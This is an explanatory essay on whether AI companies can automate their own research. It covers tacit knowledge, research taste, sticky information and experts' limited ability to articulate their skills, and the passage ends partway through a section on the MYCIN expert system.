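# Can AI developers automate their own research? Insider knowledge and tacit skill

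## What does an AI researcher's work consist of, and which parts are tacit?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ people to do this work and are trying to hand a growing share of it to AI systems, mostly AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal (a window for typing commands), and chooses each step based on the result of the last.

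If AI systems took over most of the work of AI research, each generation could help build the next, and progress might speed up sharply. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed widely about how likely this is, though most accepted that it could happen.

Some people who expect quick automation argue that AI developers should find AI research easier to automate than accountancy or law, because it is their own work. The usual reply is that much research skill is tacit. Researchers rely on knowledge that they have never stated and perhaps could not state, so nobody can turn it into instructions for an agent. Both claims depend on what AI researchers do all day and how much of it they could explain.

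Toner and colleagues found little data on what AI researchers' work consists of. They start with the two jobs that drive research at most leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs, make programs run faster and assemble datasets. The division is loose, since Toner and colleagues list interpreting surprising results as a scientist's task but analyzing results as an engineer's.

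*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives a closer description, based on one-hour interviews with eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Four of them had helped to develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects. The sample is small and the forecasts predate the agents now in daily use, but the interviewees' accounts of the work remain among the most detailed in print. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) later broke the work into more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations. Its first task for computer scientists, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", is too broad to be helpful. Epoch AI grouped its own tasks into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*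 (2026) has since adopted these phases to classify the company's use of agents.

### One project in six phases

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a researcher suspects that a new optimiser would let a language model learn as much with less computing. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program shows the model stretches of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next fragment of a word (a measure called the loss), and adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. The optimiser is the rule for making these adjustments. The researcher wants to know whether the company should use the new rule for its next large model.

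A researcher deciding whether to spend the next month on an idea can consult papers on optimisers, memos about earlier attempts and a budget of computing time, but these don't settle the question. The decision is hard because a gain on a model small enough to train overnight may shrink or vanish on one a thousand times larger. One of Owen's participants also said of some training methods for the largest models that they "haven't ever worked on small models, but now work", so a researcher who drops every idea that fails a small test will drop some good ones. Six of Owen's eight participants stressed how much these early choices matter, although by their accounts the choices take up little time. Epoch AI lists one such decision, whether to scale up a recipe for the later stages of training, among the tasks that need "taste". It split these tasks more finely than others because people disagree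 about them.

**Designing.** Much of an experiment's plan can be written down. One of Owen's participants described stating the expected size of an effect in advance, then designing an experiment with two distinct possible outcomes to distinguish between rival hypotheses. For the optimiser, the plan would list the model sizes, the data, the number of repeat runs and the settings for the old and new rules, but it would probably not explain the reasoning behind those numbers. Optimisers are sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, so a new rule with a carefully chosen learning rate can beat an old rule with a carelessly chosen one without being any better. Someone has to judge how much tuning the old rule needs for the comparison to be fair. The participants disagreed about how formulaic this detailed planning is. Part of it must be possible to convey, since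 students already carry out their advisers' ideas.

Building an experiment means writing code, which is the project's most complete written product because a program has to specify every operation exactly. One participant expected a fairly complex method to need about five rounds of debugging, and estimated that debugging, broadly counted, takes some 70% of coding time. The worst bugs produce no error message, and the program runs to the end but gives the wrong numbers. When a researcher traces one of these bugs to the optimiser, the code will contain the correction but not the hunch about where to look. Two participants doubted that researchers could hand over this phase without loss, because they come to understand an experiment partly by writing it and noticing each decision they may later have to question.

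**Running a small experiment** may take one machine for an afternoon. A large one occupies a cluster of many processors for weeks, and people have to queue it, monitor it and recover it when hardware fails. Epoch AI has a subcategory for monitoring runs, catching problems and fixing them. One participant kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and their timetable. Another said that much of their work was dealing with faults in large clusters and would never appear in a typical research paper.

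Suppose that on the third day of a training run, the loss jumps after falling smoothly, then starts to come down again. The log records every value, but a researcher has to judge from the curve whether the jump is harmless or the start of a failure that will waste the remaining weeks, often by comparing it with curves remembered from other runs. The researcher may post the decision to stop or continue in a chat message, usually without giving the reasons.

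**Analysing.** The new optimiser reaches the same loss with 8% less computing. The researcher must work out whether that is a real gain, luck in the random starting values, or a sign that the old optimiser needed more tuning. Negative results are no easier to interpret. One participant asked whether researchers would be "willing to assume that architecture doesn't work" when an agent reports a failure, since the agent may have made a mistake in the code. Supervisors have the same doubt about junior colleagues' results, but they know those colleagues and can question them. All eight participants expected automation in the five years after 2024 to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

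**Communicating.** The researcher writes a memo recommending the new optimiser, and perhaps a paper. One participant called the paper the easiest part of a project, because by then the parts of the work fit together. But a tidy paper is harder to learn the craft from, because it leaves out the abandoned versions and the reasons for abandoning them. Six participants described communication as important to their work, but they mostly meant informal talk within a project and often treated papers and documentation as an afterthought.

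### Tacit knowledge and the laser builders

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in practice but has not stated, and may be unable to state. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have such knowledge, as Collins (2001) recounts in a study of laboratory measurement. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) gives Polanyi's slogan as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people who ride bicycles keep their balance without being able to describe how. A company that hopes to automate a job can ask experts about knowledge they have merely never mentioned, but asking will not help if they are unable to put it into words.

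The best-known laboratory study of the problem concerns a laser. In the late 1960s physicists wanted more power from gas lasers, which meant running them at higher pressure. At higher pressure an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc, but the laser needs it spread evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by sending very short pulses of current across the tube. It kept the device secret until 1970, when it announced it as the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. Other laboratories then began trying to copy it.

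For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of each laboratory in his sample about how they had learned to build a TEA laser. He chose it because it was cheap by the standards of physics, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another within days. Success was also easy to recognise, because the laser either worked or did not.

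Collins found no scientist who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had got something essential through personal contact. Nobody succeeded if their only informant was a go-between who had never built the device. Even people who learned from a successful builder who was apparently holding nothing back tended to need a long period of contact, and some still failed.

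In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described one of the missing pieces. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores charge and releases it suddenly. The circuit diagram looks the same wherever the capacitor sits, and someone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire up to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which slows sudden changes in current, would be too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser saw a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

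Collins's study shows that competent people can have an accurate description, the money and the motive, and still fail because they lack something that no one thought to write down. Collins offered the study as an illustration, and one device in one period cannot show how common such gaps are.

### Collins's three kinds, and where AI research fits

Anyone could state the length of a wire in a sentence, but Collins took decades to develop the implications of this. Henry observes in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that Polanyi was concerned with the process of knowing, whereas Collins came to ask which kinds of tacit knowledge people could in principle make explicit. Collins distinguishes three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

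*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". The people who have it may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that someone else needs to be told. They can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's ability to balance. The cyclist cannot describe it, but Collins thinks science could in principle.

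*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in its life. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but how far a loaf can stray from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat bread. He sees no way to make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but says a future discovery about social life could prove him wrong.

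The kinds of tacit knowledge Collins describes usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who in every case has to spend time with someone who knows. So even if people learn a craft only by apprenticeship, it may be possible to write it down; perhaps nobody has tried. Collins also counts building a machine as one way of making knowledge explicit. On that view, a machine might be able to perform a skill that an expert can't explain.

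AI research involves a great deal of relational knowledge, including the quirks of a particular cluster, the settings that authors leave out of papers, and the results that companies keep from competitors. One of Owen's participants had to reverse-engineer a processor's design to write faster code for it, although the manufacturer's engineers presumably knew the design.

Somatic knowledge in the strict sense hardly features, since the physical side of the job is typing. The closest thing is a researcher's trained ability to spot trouble in a loss curve. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reproducing papers, built around Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. It does count using training logs to judge whether code is correct as somatic knowledge, but it applies the term to anything one can determine only by running the program. That is much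 broader than Collins's sense and has little to do with bodies.

Collective tacit knowledge is harder to identify. Li and colleagues give the example of standard conventions for preparing data, which a newcomer could pick up by comparing many programs, but somebody could list those conventions. Judging how much tuning makes a comparison fair, or how large an improvement must be before colleagues take it seriously, seems closer to Collins's baker, because the answer depends on what a community accepts, and that changes over time. I would not expect a list of past answers to settle the next case. Collins made the same objection about algebra in 1974, arguing that a list of every past use of the symbol x would be no guide to using it in future.

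The laser is an imperfect model for AI research. A laboratory could not send its working laser to everyone who wanted one, but an AI researcher can copy a colleague's program exactly, including details that neither of them has noticed. Those details often include the software equivalent of the capacitor. Copying the code doesn't teach the researcher which details matter, however, and they will need to know that as soon as a new project requires changing the program.

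### Research taste

AI researchers call the judgement they use throughout the six phases "research taste". It guides open-ended decisions, such as which experiment to run next or when to give up on an idea. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues in *How I Think About My Research Process* that taste includes picking good problems, noticing whether an odd result deserves investigation, and designing an experiment that separates one explanation from another. People often use the term only for the first of these.

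The AI researcher Jason Wei draws the boundary differently in *Practicing AI research*. He treats choosing ideas as one skill and designing and executing experiments as another. He finds the design typically straightforward, and thinks most people, himself included, should spend more time choosing ideas. He completely gave up research on medical images and moved to language once he saw that he was getting little traction.

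Nanda describes research taste as largely learned and partly open to explanation. It includes intuition, a view of which questions matter to the field, and a body of concepts and known results that a researcher can reason through aloud. That reasoning can support an intuition or overrule it. The tacit part of taste is mainly the intuition, and Nanda compares acquiring it to training a neural network because it starts out poor and improves with examples.

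Examples accumulate slowly. A researcher can see whether a bug fix worked in minutes and how a small experiment turned out in hours or days, but may wait months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing. Someone who starts two projects a year has twenty outcomes to learn from after a decade. Even those are hard to interpret, since a good idea can fail through bad execution and a poor one can succeed by luck. Nanda therefore expects people to become good at small tactical decisions well before strategic ones, and warns that they tend to become confident before they become accurate. A mentor shortens the wait by judging an idea immediately. Nanda advises students to predict the mentor's answer before asking, and to look into every case where they guessed wrong.

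That advice resembles the two main ways in which AI models learn skills that nobody has explained to them. In imitation learning, developers train a model to reproduce recorded human actions. In reinforcement learning, they let the model try things and reward good outcomes, without showing it the right actions. Neither method requires an expert to explain anything, but imitation needs a record of what the expert did, and reinforcement needs an outcome that someone can score. It is easy to score a bug fix, but hard to score a judgement about whether an optimiser will still help at a thousand times the size.

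## Why might AI developers find their own work easier to automate than other people's?

The argument that AI developers have an insider advantage in automating their own work usually appears as a brief remark in a longer forecast. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI systems could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, mainly because the job is done entirely on a computer and is relatively simple. Researchers read papers, think of an idea, test it, interpret the result and start again. In a footnote, he added that researchers at AI companies know this job "really well", so they will find it intuitive to make models good at it, and that they have "huge incentives" to try.

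Toner and colleagues say researchers at the leading companies have a "dual advantage" in using AI for their work. They build the models, so they can shape tasks to suit the models' strengths and avoid their weaknesses. They also know AI research better than any other work, so they naturally develop and test new models with it in mind. One company employee at the 2025 workshop said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made by himself. (An environment is a practice task in a simulated workspace, with a way of scoring the model's attempt.) Another researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Neither anecdote includes a comparison with an outsider.

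Paleka (2025) argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that the advantage belongs more to the company than to the individual researcher. A researcher who works faster helps to produce better models, but those models make that researcher only a little faster in return. A company's managers know where its research gets stuck. They can train models to help at those points, record what the researchers do, and move people and computing power to the problem, and each gain makes the next one easier to get. Paleka expects AI research to be automated more steadily than other intellectual work because every serious competitor is already pushing on it constantly. For the same reason, Paleka would find it odd if the industry had left easy gains untouched.

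Paleka thinks companies should directly target modest tasks, such as turning instructions into code, launching experiments and fixing small faults, looking for bugs, and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and companies can generate plenty of scored examples of them. Research taste is not among them because, in Paleka's view, nobody really knows how to train for it.

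### What the advantage consists of

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants an agent to watch training runs overnight and wake someone if a run is failing. She knows the job is worth automating because she has lost sleep over it, and she knows roughly how far to trust current models to read a noisy chart. In an afternoon she can write down which alarms matter, which machines fail harmlessly every night and whom to call. Afterwards she can tell quickly whether the agent woke a colleague for nothing. She uses what she already knows to choose the task, specify it and check the output, while an equally good programmer from outside would have to learn it first.

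Her employer also has advantages that don't depend on what she knows. It owns the logs of past runs, the history of every program and the chat messages in which people decided whether to stop or continue a run. The work runs on its own machines, so it can often test a change to the agent within hours. It has no outside customer to persuade. AI research, unlike medicine or law, requires no licence, so the company can start using a half-reliable agent immediately and accept the mistakes. It also has more reason to automate this job than any other, because faster research should help with everything else it does.

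The objection that research skill is tacit mainly weakens the advantage developers have in specifying their work. It weakens their advantage in checking results less, because people often recognise a bad result that they could not have described in advance. It doesn't affect who owns the logs or who needs a licence. If models can learn from records or scored outcomes, an AI company could still find its researchers' work easier to automate than an accountancy firm's, even if those researchers cannot explain their skill.

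A strong motive to automate a job makes automation likely to come sooner, but it doesn't make the job easier to automate. If AI companies spend heavily on automating research and hardly anything on automating land surveying, research will probably be automated first even if surveying is easier to automate. Anyone who uses the order in which jobs are automated as evidence for the insider advantage has to account for such differences in spending.

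### Sticky information

The argument from knowledge has a precedent in the study of innovation. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel of MIT argued that technical information is often "sticky", meaning that it is costly to move to where it is needed in a form the recipient can use. Economists had mostly assumed that passing on information costs almost nothing. Stickiness depends partly on the recipient, so an engineer may need one sentence to tell a colleague something that would take a week to explain to a visitor.

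Tacit information is only one kind of sticky information, as von Hippel notes in his *Collected Papers*. Information can also be sticky because the recipient lacks the background to use it, because the owner charges for it, or because there is a lot of it and nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. Von Hippel quotes a scientist whom Harry Collins interviewed about copying a gravitational-wave detector. The scientist said that the critical detail might be how the original builder glued on his sensors, and that the builder might forget to mention that his technician always weighted them down with a copy of *Physical Review*. Like the position of the capacitor in the TEA laser, that detail would be easy to state if anyone thought of it.

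Transferring know-how can be expensive even when everyone cooperates. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study by David Teece of 26 projects that transferred technology between countries. Teece counted the cost of passing on and absorbing know-how, such as manufacturing procedures and quality control, but not the cost of machines or blueprints. The know-how cost averaged 19% of a project's total cost and ranged from 2% to 59%.

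Von Hippel concluded that people tend to solve a problem wherever the sticky information is. Many problems need information from two places, because the users of a product know what they need and its makers know what their technology can do, so the work moves back and forth. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 breakdowns of factory machines that assembled circuit boards. The machines' designers worked in a laboratory two or three hours' drive away. Diagnosis moved between the factory and the laboratory about twice per breakdown on average, and as many as seven times. No single fact was very hard to send, but the designers could not tell which facts they needed until they had started looking in the factory.

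An AI company that tries to automate an accountant's job is in much the same position as those designers. The accountant knows which client always files late and which supplier's invoices need extra checking, while the company knows how to get useful work out of a model. When the job is AI research, the company has both kinds of knowledge, and sometimes a single employee does. For example, the employee who generated a thousand training environments already knew what an AI researcher's work involves.

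Even researchers in the same field seem to lack useful knowledge if they work outside the leading companies. Aschenbrenner argues that academics contribute so little to the most advanced models partly because they lack the detailed knowledge about training that has built up inside the companies. He says they don't know which problems matter and often compare a new method with a badly tuned old one, the same trap as in the optimiser project. However, he was replying to a friend who blamed academics' shortage of computing power, and that shortage may well be the bigger reason.

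Information can also be sticky within a company. Von Hippel (1998), in *Economics of Product Development by Users*, cites a study by Gabriel Szulanski of 38 "best practices" that firms tried to pass on internally. The main obstacles were recipients who lacked the background to absorb the practice, incomplete or badly recorded information, and a distant, laborious relationship between source and recipient. In a large AI company, the people who train coding agents may rarely speak to the people who compare optimisers. If so, the insider advantage will be smaller than it looks from outside.

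### A worked example

In this invented example, a team could save 100 hours of work by automating a task. An outsider and an insider, equally good at building AI tools, each work out whether automating it is worth the effort.

| Hours | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Specifying the task | 60 | 10 |
| Checking the output | 25 | 15 |
| Total cost | 115 | 55 |
| Net gain from saving 100 hours | −15 | +45 |

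The outsider would spend 115 hours to save 100, and so has no reason to start. The insider would spend 55 hours to save the same 100, a net saving of 45. Specifying the task accounts for 50 of the 60 extra hours the outsider would spend.

If nobody can specify the task, neither the insider nor the outsider can build the tool this way, so the insider has no advantage. The advantage also nearly disappears if the task is so well documented that the outsider can specify it in 10 hours, because the outsider's total falls to 65 hours and the gain rises to 35. The insider's advantage is therefore greatest when the work depends on knowledge that insiders could describe if asked but outsiders would need weeks to find out, which includes much of the relational tacit knowledge in AI research.

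An outsider can also make up the time spent specifying a task by selling the same tool twice. Two teams with identical work would save 200 hours, and the outsider would spend 30 hours on building, 60 on specifying and 50 on checking, for a net saving of 60 hours. But customers' needs tend to differ. If the outsider has to specify the task afresh for each customer, two customers save only as many hours as the outsider spends, and each further customer adds a net saving of 15 hours. On these numbers, outsiders would do well with standard tools but poorly with unusual jobs.

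Von Hippel points out that people get better at a type of problem by solving many of them, which is a reason to bring problems to outside specialists. But a specialist supplier may prefer a solution that is good enough for many customers, while users want one that fits their own circumstances exactly. Users therefore have a reason to do the work themselves even when their knowledge is easy to pass on.

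The table assumes that both parties can build the tool in 30 hours. An accountant who automates her own work would, as an insider, need only 25 hours for specifying and checking, but she might need 100 hours to build the tool. Her total would be 125 hours, so she would lose time as well. Makers of custom computer chips once had a similar problem. A customer described the chip it wanted, the manufacturer designed it and made an expensive prototype, and the two sides went back and forth over the faults. Manufacturers later put their knowledge of the production process into design software, and customers began to design the chips themselves.

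An AI agent that takes instructions in plain English might do for the accountant what the design software did for those customers. If it cut her building time to 30 hours, her total would be 55, the same as that of the AI company's insider. People in every profession have inside knowledge of their own work, so good general tools should give many of them this part of the advantage. AI developers could still retrain the model when instructions are not enough, which most accountants cannot do.

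### The cost of learning other people's work

The amount AI companies spend on outside customers is a rough guide to how hard it is to automate other people's work. These companies now rely on "forward-deployed engineers". *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes them as software engineers who alternate between a customer's team and their own company's product teams. The data-analysis company Palantir shaped the role and until 2016 had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all turned to them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026).

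In May 2026 OpenAI set up a majority-owned business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to do this work. It launched with more than $4 billion of investment (The Decoder, *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook*). OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the engineers sit with a customer's staff and "understand the workflow" before they connect a model to it (ITPro, *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch*).

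Some of this money pays for work other than learning unstated knowledge. The Decoder attributes Palantir's need for on-site engineers to customers' mismatched old data systems, complex workflows and strict security requirements. An outsider needs permission to read a database, no matter how well its owners can describe it.

The Spanish bank BBVA's attempt to build an AI tool for analysing credit risk suggests that knowing the work is not enough to automate it. Zhao, in a Chinese-language report for the news site Wallstreetcn, relays a Wall Street Journal account of the project. BBVA's own team had spent months on the tool when an OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which some agents reviewed the output of others, and its accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA's staff were insiders who knew credit risk and worked for the bank that owned the data, but they didn't know how to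 get good work out of the models. BBVA is a founding partner of OpenAI's new business, so this may be a flattering example, but it still supports the half of Toner and colleagues' dual advantage that concerns knowledge of the models.

Toner and colleagues also discuss what they call "last-mile" data. To make a model good at a particular job, a company may need large amounts of data from that job. AI companies can readily collect this data for AI research, but for farming they have to go to farmers, as OpenAI's engineers did in Iowa during a project with the tractor maker John Deere. Toner and colleagues think a company could conceivably automate AI R&D fully and still lack the data to use the resulting systems well in other fields. Some workshop participants disagreed because they found it self-evident that an AI system able to do AI research could do much else.

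Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes the more pessimistic view further. He argues that the data needed to automate most jobs doesn't exist anywhere, and that some of it will come into being only when models deal with real customers, whose preferences nobody can know in advance. Making models learn from fewer examples wouldn't solve this, because there would be no examples to learn from. Reed calls his own claims bombastic, and he supports them with arguments rather than measurements. If he is right, AI companies' advantage in automating their own work would not carry over quickly to other people's work.

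### Did coding come first because developers knew it well?

Paleka wrote in 2025 that coding agents were basically the only competent agents so far. This looks like evidence of an insider advantage, since programming is a large part of AI developers' own work. A rival explanation is that coding was the easiest job for anyone to automate, because so much code is public and a computer can check whether it works.

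Reed argues that programming is easier to automate because of the data available for training. Most of what people have written about a job is description, commentary or advice, whereas a program is the finished work itself. A model that learns to predict the next line of a program is practising programming, but one that learns to predict the next line of a book about negotiation is practising writing about negotiation. Reed likens this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, AI companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make the same progress in coding.

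Code is also unusually easy to check. A computer can run a program against tests and return a score, often within seconds, so a model can practise by reinforcement learning without a person judging each attempt. Toner and colleagues report that some people who expect slow progress suspect the tasks now being automated are unusually easy to define, describe and assess, so success with them is weak evidence that other tasks can be automated.

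The two explanations give different predictions for work that is familiar to AI developers but hard to check, and for work that is easy to check but unfamiliar to them. Developers know how to choose a research direction at least as well as they know how to write code, but Toner and colleagues found that AI was most useful in engineering tasks, especially coding. Few AI developers are lawyers, yet Reed notes that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice, without coming close to practising law. The exam is a written test with a marking scheme, and people have published a great deal of material for it. Both cases favour the rival explanation, but only weakly. AI may have lagged at choosing a direction because nobody can specify how to do it, which is also consistent with the insider argument.

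Another explanation, from Paleka, is that the industry deliberately concentrated on automating engineering and was too small to have many priorities. If so, engineering came first partly by choice. That choice was probably related to the other explanations, since a company looking for a first target would favour work it understood and could score easily.

Familiarity probably mattered more once companies had used up the easy gains from public code and began to build training environments. Reed cites a claim by Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, that each one takes an engineer about a week to build and addresses a single failure seen in a leading model. The engineer has to recognise the failure, invent a task that exposes it and write a fair test. A programmer can do all of this for a programming task but would need an accountant's help for a tax return.

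Even when a computer can score a task, someone who knows the work has to judge whether the score means anything. Reed gives the example of SWE-bench, a collection of problems taken from real software projects, where the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. AI developers are well placed to notice this because they review code and know what a colleague would reject. They would be less likely to notice that a model's audit satisfied every item on a checklist but missed something an experienced auditor would have seen.

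Public data and easy checking therefore seem to explain most of coding's early lead, while familiarity may have helped with the later improvements. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that would separate these effects. Researchers could compare programming with financial modelling in spreadsheets, which a computer can also partly check but which few AI developers do for a living. If a given improvement took much more effort in spreadsheets, even with similar amounts of data, that would be evidence that familiarity helps.

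Most of the work that AI companies have yet to automate in their own research is less public and harder to check than coding. To automate it, they will have to rely more on what their researchers know. Those researchers can specify the work with little effort, but only the part they can put into words.

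## How much of their own skill can experts put into words?

Experts often describe their own work badly. The most detailed measurements come from surgery, where researchers can count the steps a teacher includes when explaining an operation aloud. They do this with *cognitive task analysis*, a set of methods, mostly structured interviews, for finding out what skilled people notice and decide as they work. Ordinary task analysis can stop at visible actions. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* explains that cognitive task analysis also looks for decisions that can't be observed directly and for the concepts behind an expert's strategy.

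### Surgeons describing operations

Richard Clark of the University of Southern California and several surgeons have used the method to test how completely experts explain a procedure. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to a doctor early in training. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, then to describe the procedure again and add anything they had missed. The lead researcher then interviewed them with structured questions about their decisions.

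The team used the interviews to compile a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points, then compared both with what the surgeons had said while teaching. A surgeon who told the learner to pass the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the bowel, got credit for mentioning that step, but had to say how to do it to get credit for explaining it.

| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
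|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One decision on the list was how hard a doctor can push without causing harm, which a beginner would badly need to know. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automatic skill. With years of practice, the separate steps of a task blend together and run without conscious attention, and the expert loses access to them.

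The paper gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others. A bigger weakness is that the team found no accepted list of steps to mark against, so it relied on the same three surgeons. They could contribute only what a surgeon can say when asked the right question, so the study could not count any part of the skill that couldn't be put into words.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a study of three surgeons filmed teaching a cricothyrotomy, which opens an emergency airway through the front of the neck. Three other surgeons helped produce a master list of the knowledge, actions and decisions involved. On average, the surgeons who taught on film left out 71% of the relevant medical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, though the last figure is based on only five decisions. They explained how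 to perform an action just 13% of the time.

When a researcher later asked the same surgeons to recall the procedure, they described 44% of the 46 items on the list, hardly more than the roughly 40% they had covered while teaching. Simplifying for a beginner therefore probably explains little of what they had left out.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, interviewed ten trauma surgeons about inserting a temporary tube to carry blood through an injured artery in the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. One surgeon, chosen at random, gave a much fuller account in a cognitive task analysis interview. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the surgeon.

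*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* treats it as typical for medical experts to leave out about 70% of critical decisions when teaching novices. The underlying studies each covered only a few surgeons and one procedure, which is weak evidence for a general figure. They do support the more modest claim that good teachers can unintentionally leave out more than half of the decisions.

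Experts are also unlikely to notice these gaps, because they misjudge what beginners find hard. In 1999 Pamela Hinds published an experiment in which people predicted how long a first-time mobile phone user would need to learn simple tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail. According to a summary by the training company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds did not measure whether experts leave out steps, but both mistakes may have the same cause, since someone who no longer notices a step will not allow time for it or think to write it down.

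### Do people know why they decide as they do?

An expert can also give a complete account that is wrong. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, and are right only when it happens to be the real one.

In the best-known of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Yet nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

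Another study gives more direct evidence of where the stated reasons come from. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. An outsider could therefore have guessed most of what the readers reported about their own reactions.

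Suppose a senior researcher stops a training run and writes that the loss was rising too fast. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, that explanation may just be the one any colleague would have given, while the decision depended on something else in the chart. In that case, an agent that followed the written rule would stop the wrong runs.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also conceded that their studies could not show how accurately people would explain their decisions if someone interrupted them mid-decision or coached them beforehand to watch their own thinking.

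Smith and Miller went further in a 1978 reply, arguing that the theory was unfalsifiable and that it defined causes in a way that denied people any knowledge of them. They also objected to the statistical tests in several of the experiments. They reanalysed one experiment, by Nisbett and a colleague, and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers ask when people have such access rather than whether they do.

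*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the shoppers' ignorance of what caused their decision is different from ignorance of the process of deciding. The paper may be right about introspection, but the distinction is little help to someone writing instructions, because instructions have to include whatever causes the choice.

Recent experiments partly answer Smith and Miller's question. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then estimated how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these estimates with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlations in two studies of homes were 0.80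 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. For choices between films, the average was 0.57.

Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. Participants therefore seem to have known something about their own thinking that they could not have inferred from their behaviour alone. They were less reliable about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had used a shortcut.

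The experimenters gave these participants the list of features, and a researcher watching a training run has no such help. People seem to report well on factors they weigh deliberately, but badly on influences they never thought of as factors, such as an object's place in a row. Similarly, experts can easily miss a step that has become automatic, because they no longer experience it as a decision.

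### Turning interviews into rules

AI researchers ran into these limits when they built *expert systems*, programs meant to match a specialist's judgement by applying a large set of rules. Getting the rules from specialists was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the team that built the medical system MYCIN at Stanford, describes the procedure. A *knowledge engineer* learned enough about the field to ask sensible questions and helped the expert name the concepts that mattered. This was the hardest stage, partly because the engineer started out as a novice, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably inadequate for solving difficult problems.

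The expert then proposed rules. The engineer added them to the program and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken. If something had, the two discussed it and revised the rules. Otherwise the expert tried the program on new cases until it made a mistake, and the cycle began again.

MYCIN advised doctors on infections. One of its rules, RULE200, comes to this in plain English:

*If the organism came from the blood, is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen, and entered the body through the gut, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that it is* Bacteroides.

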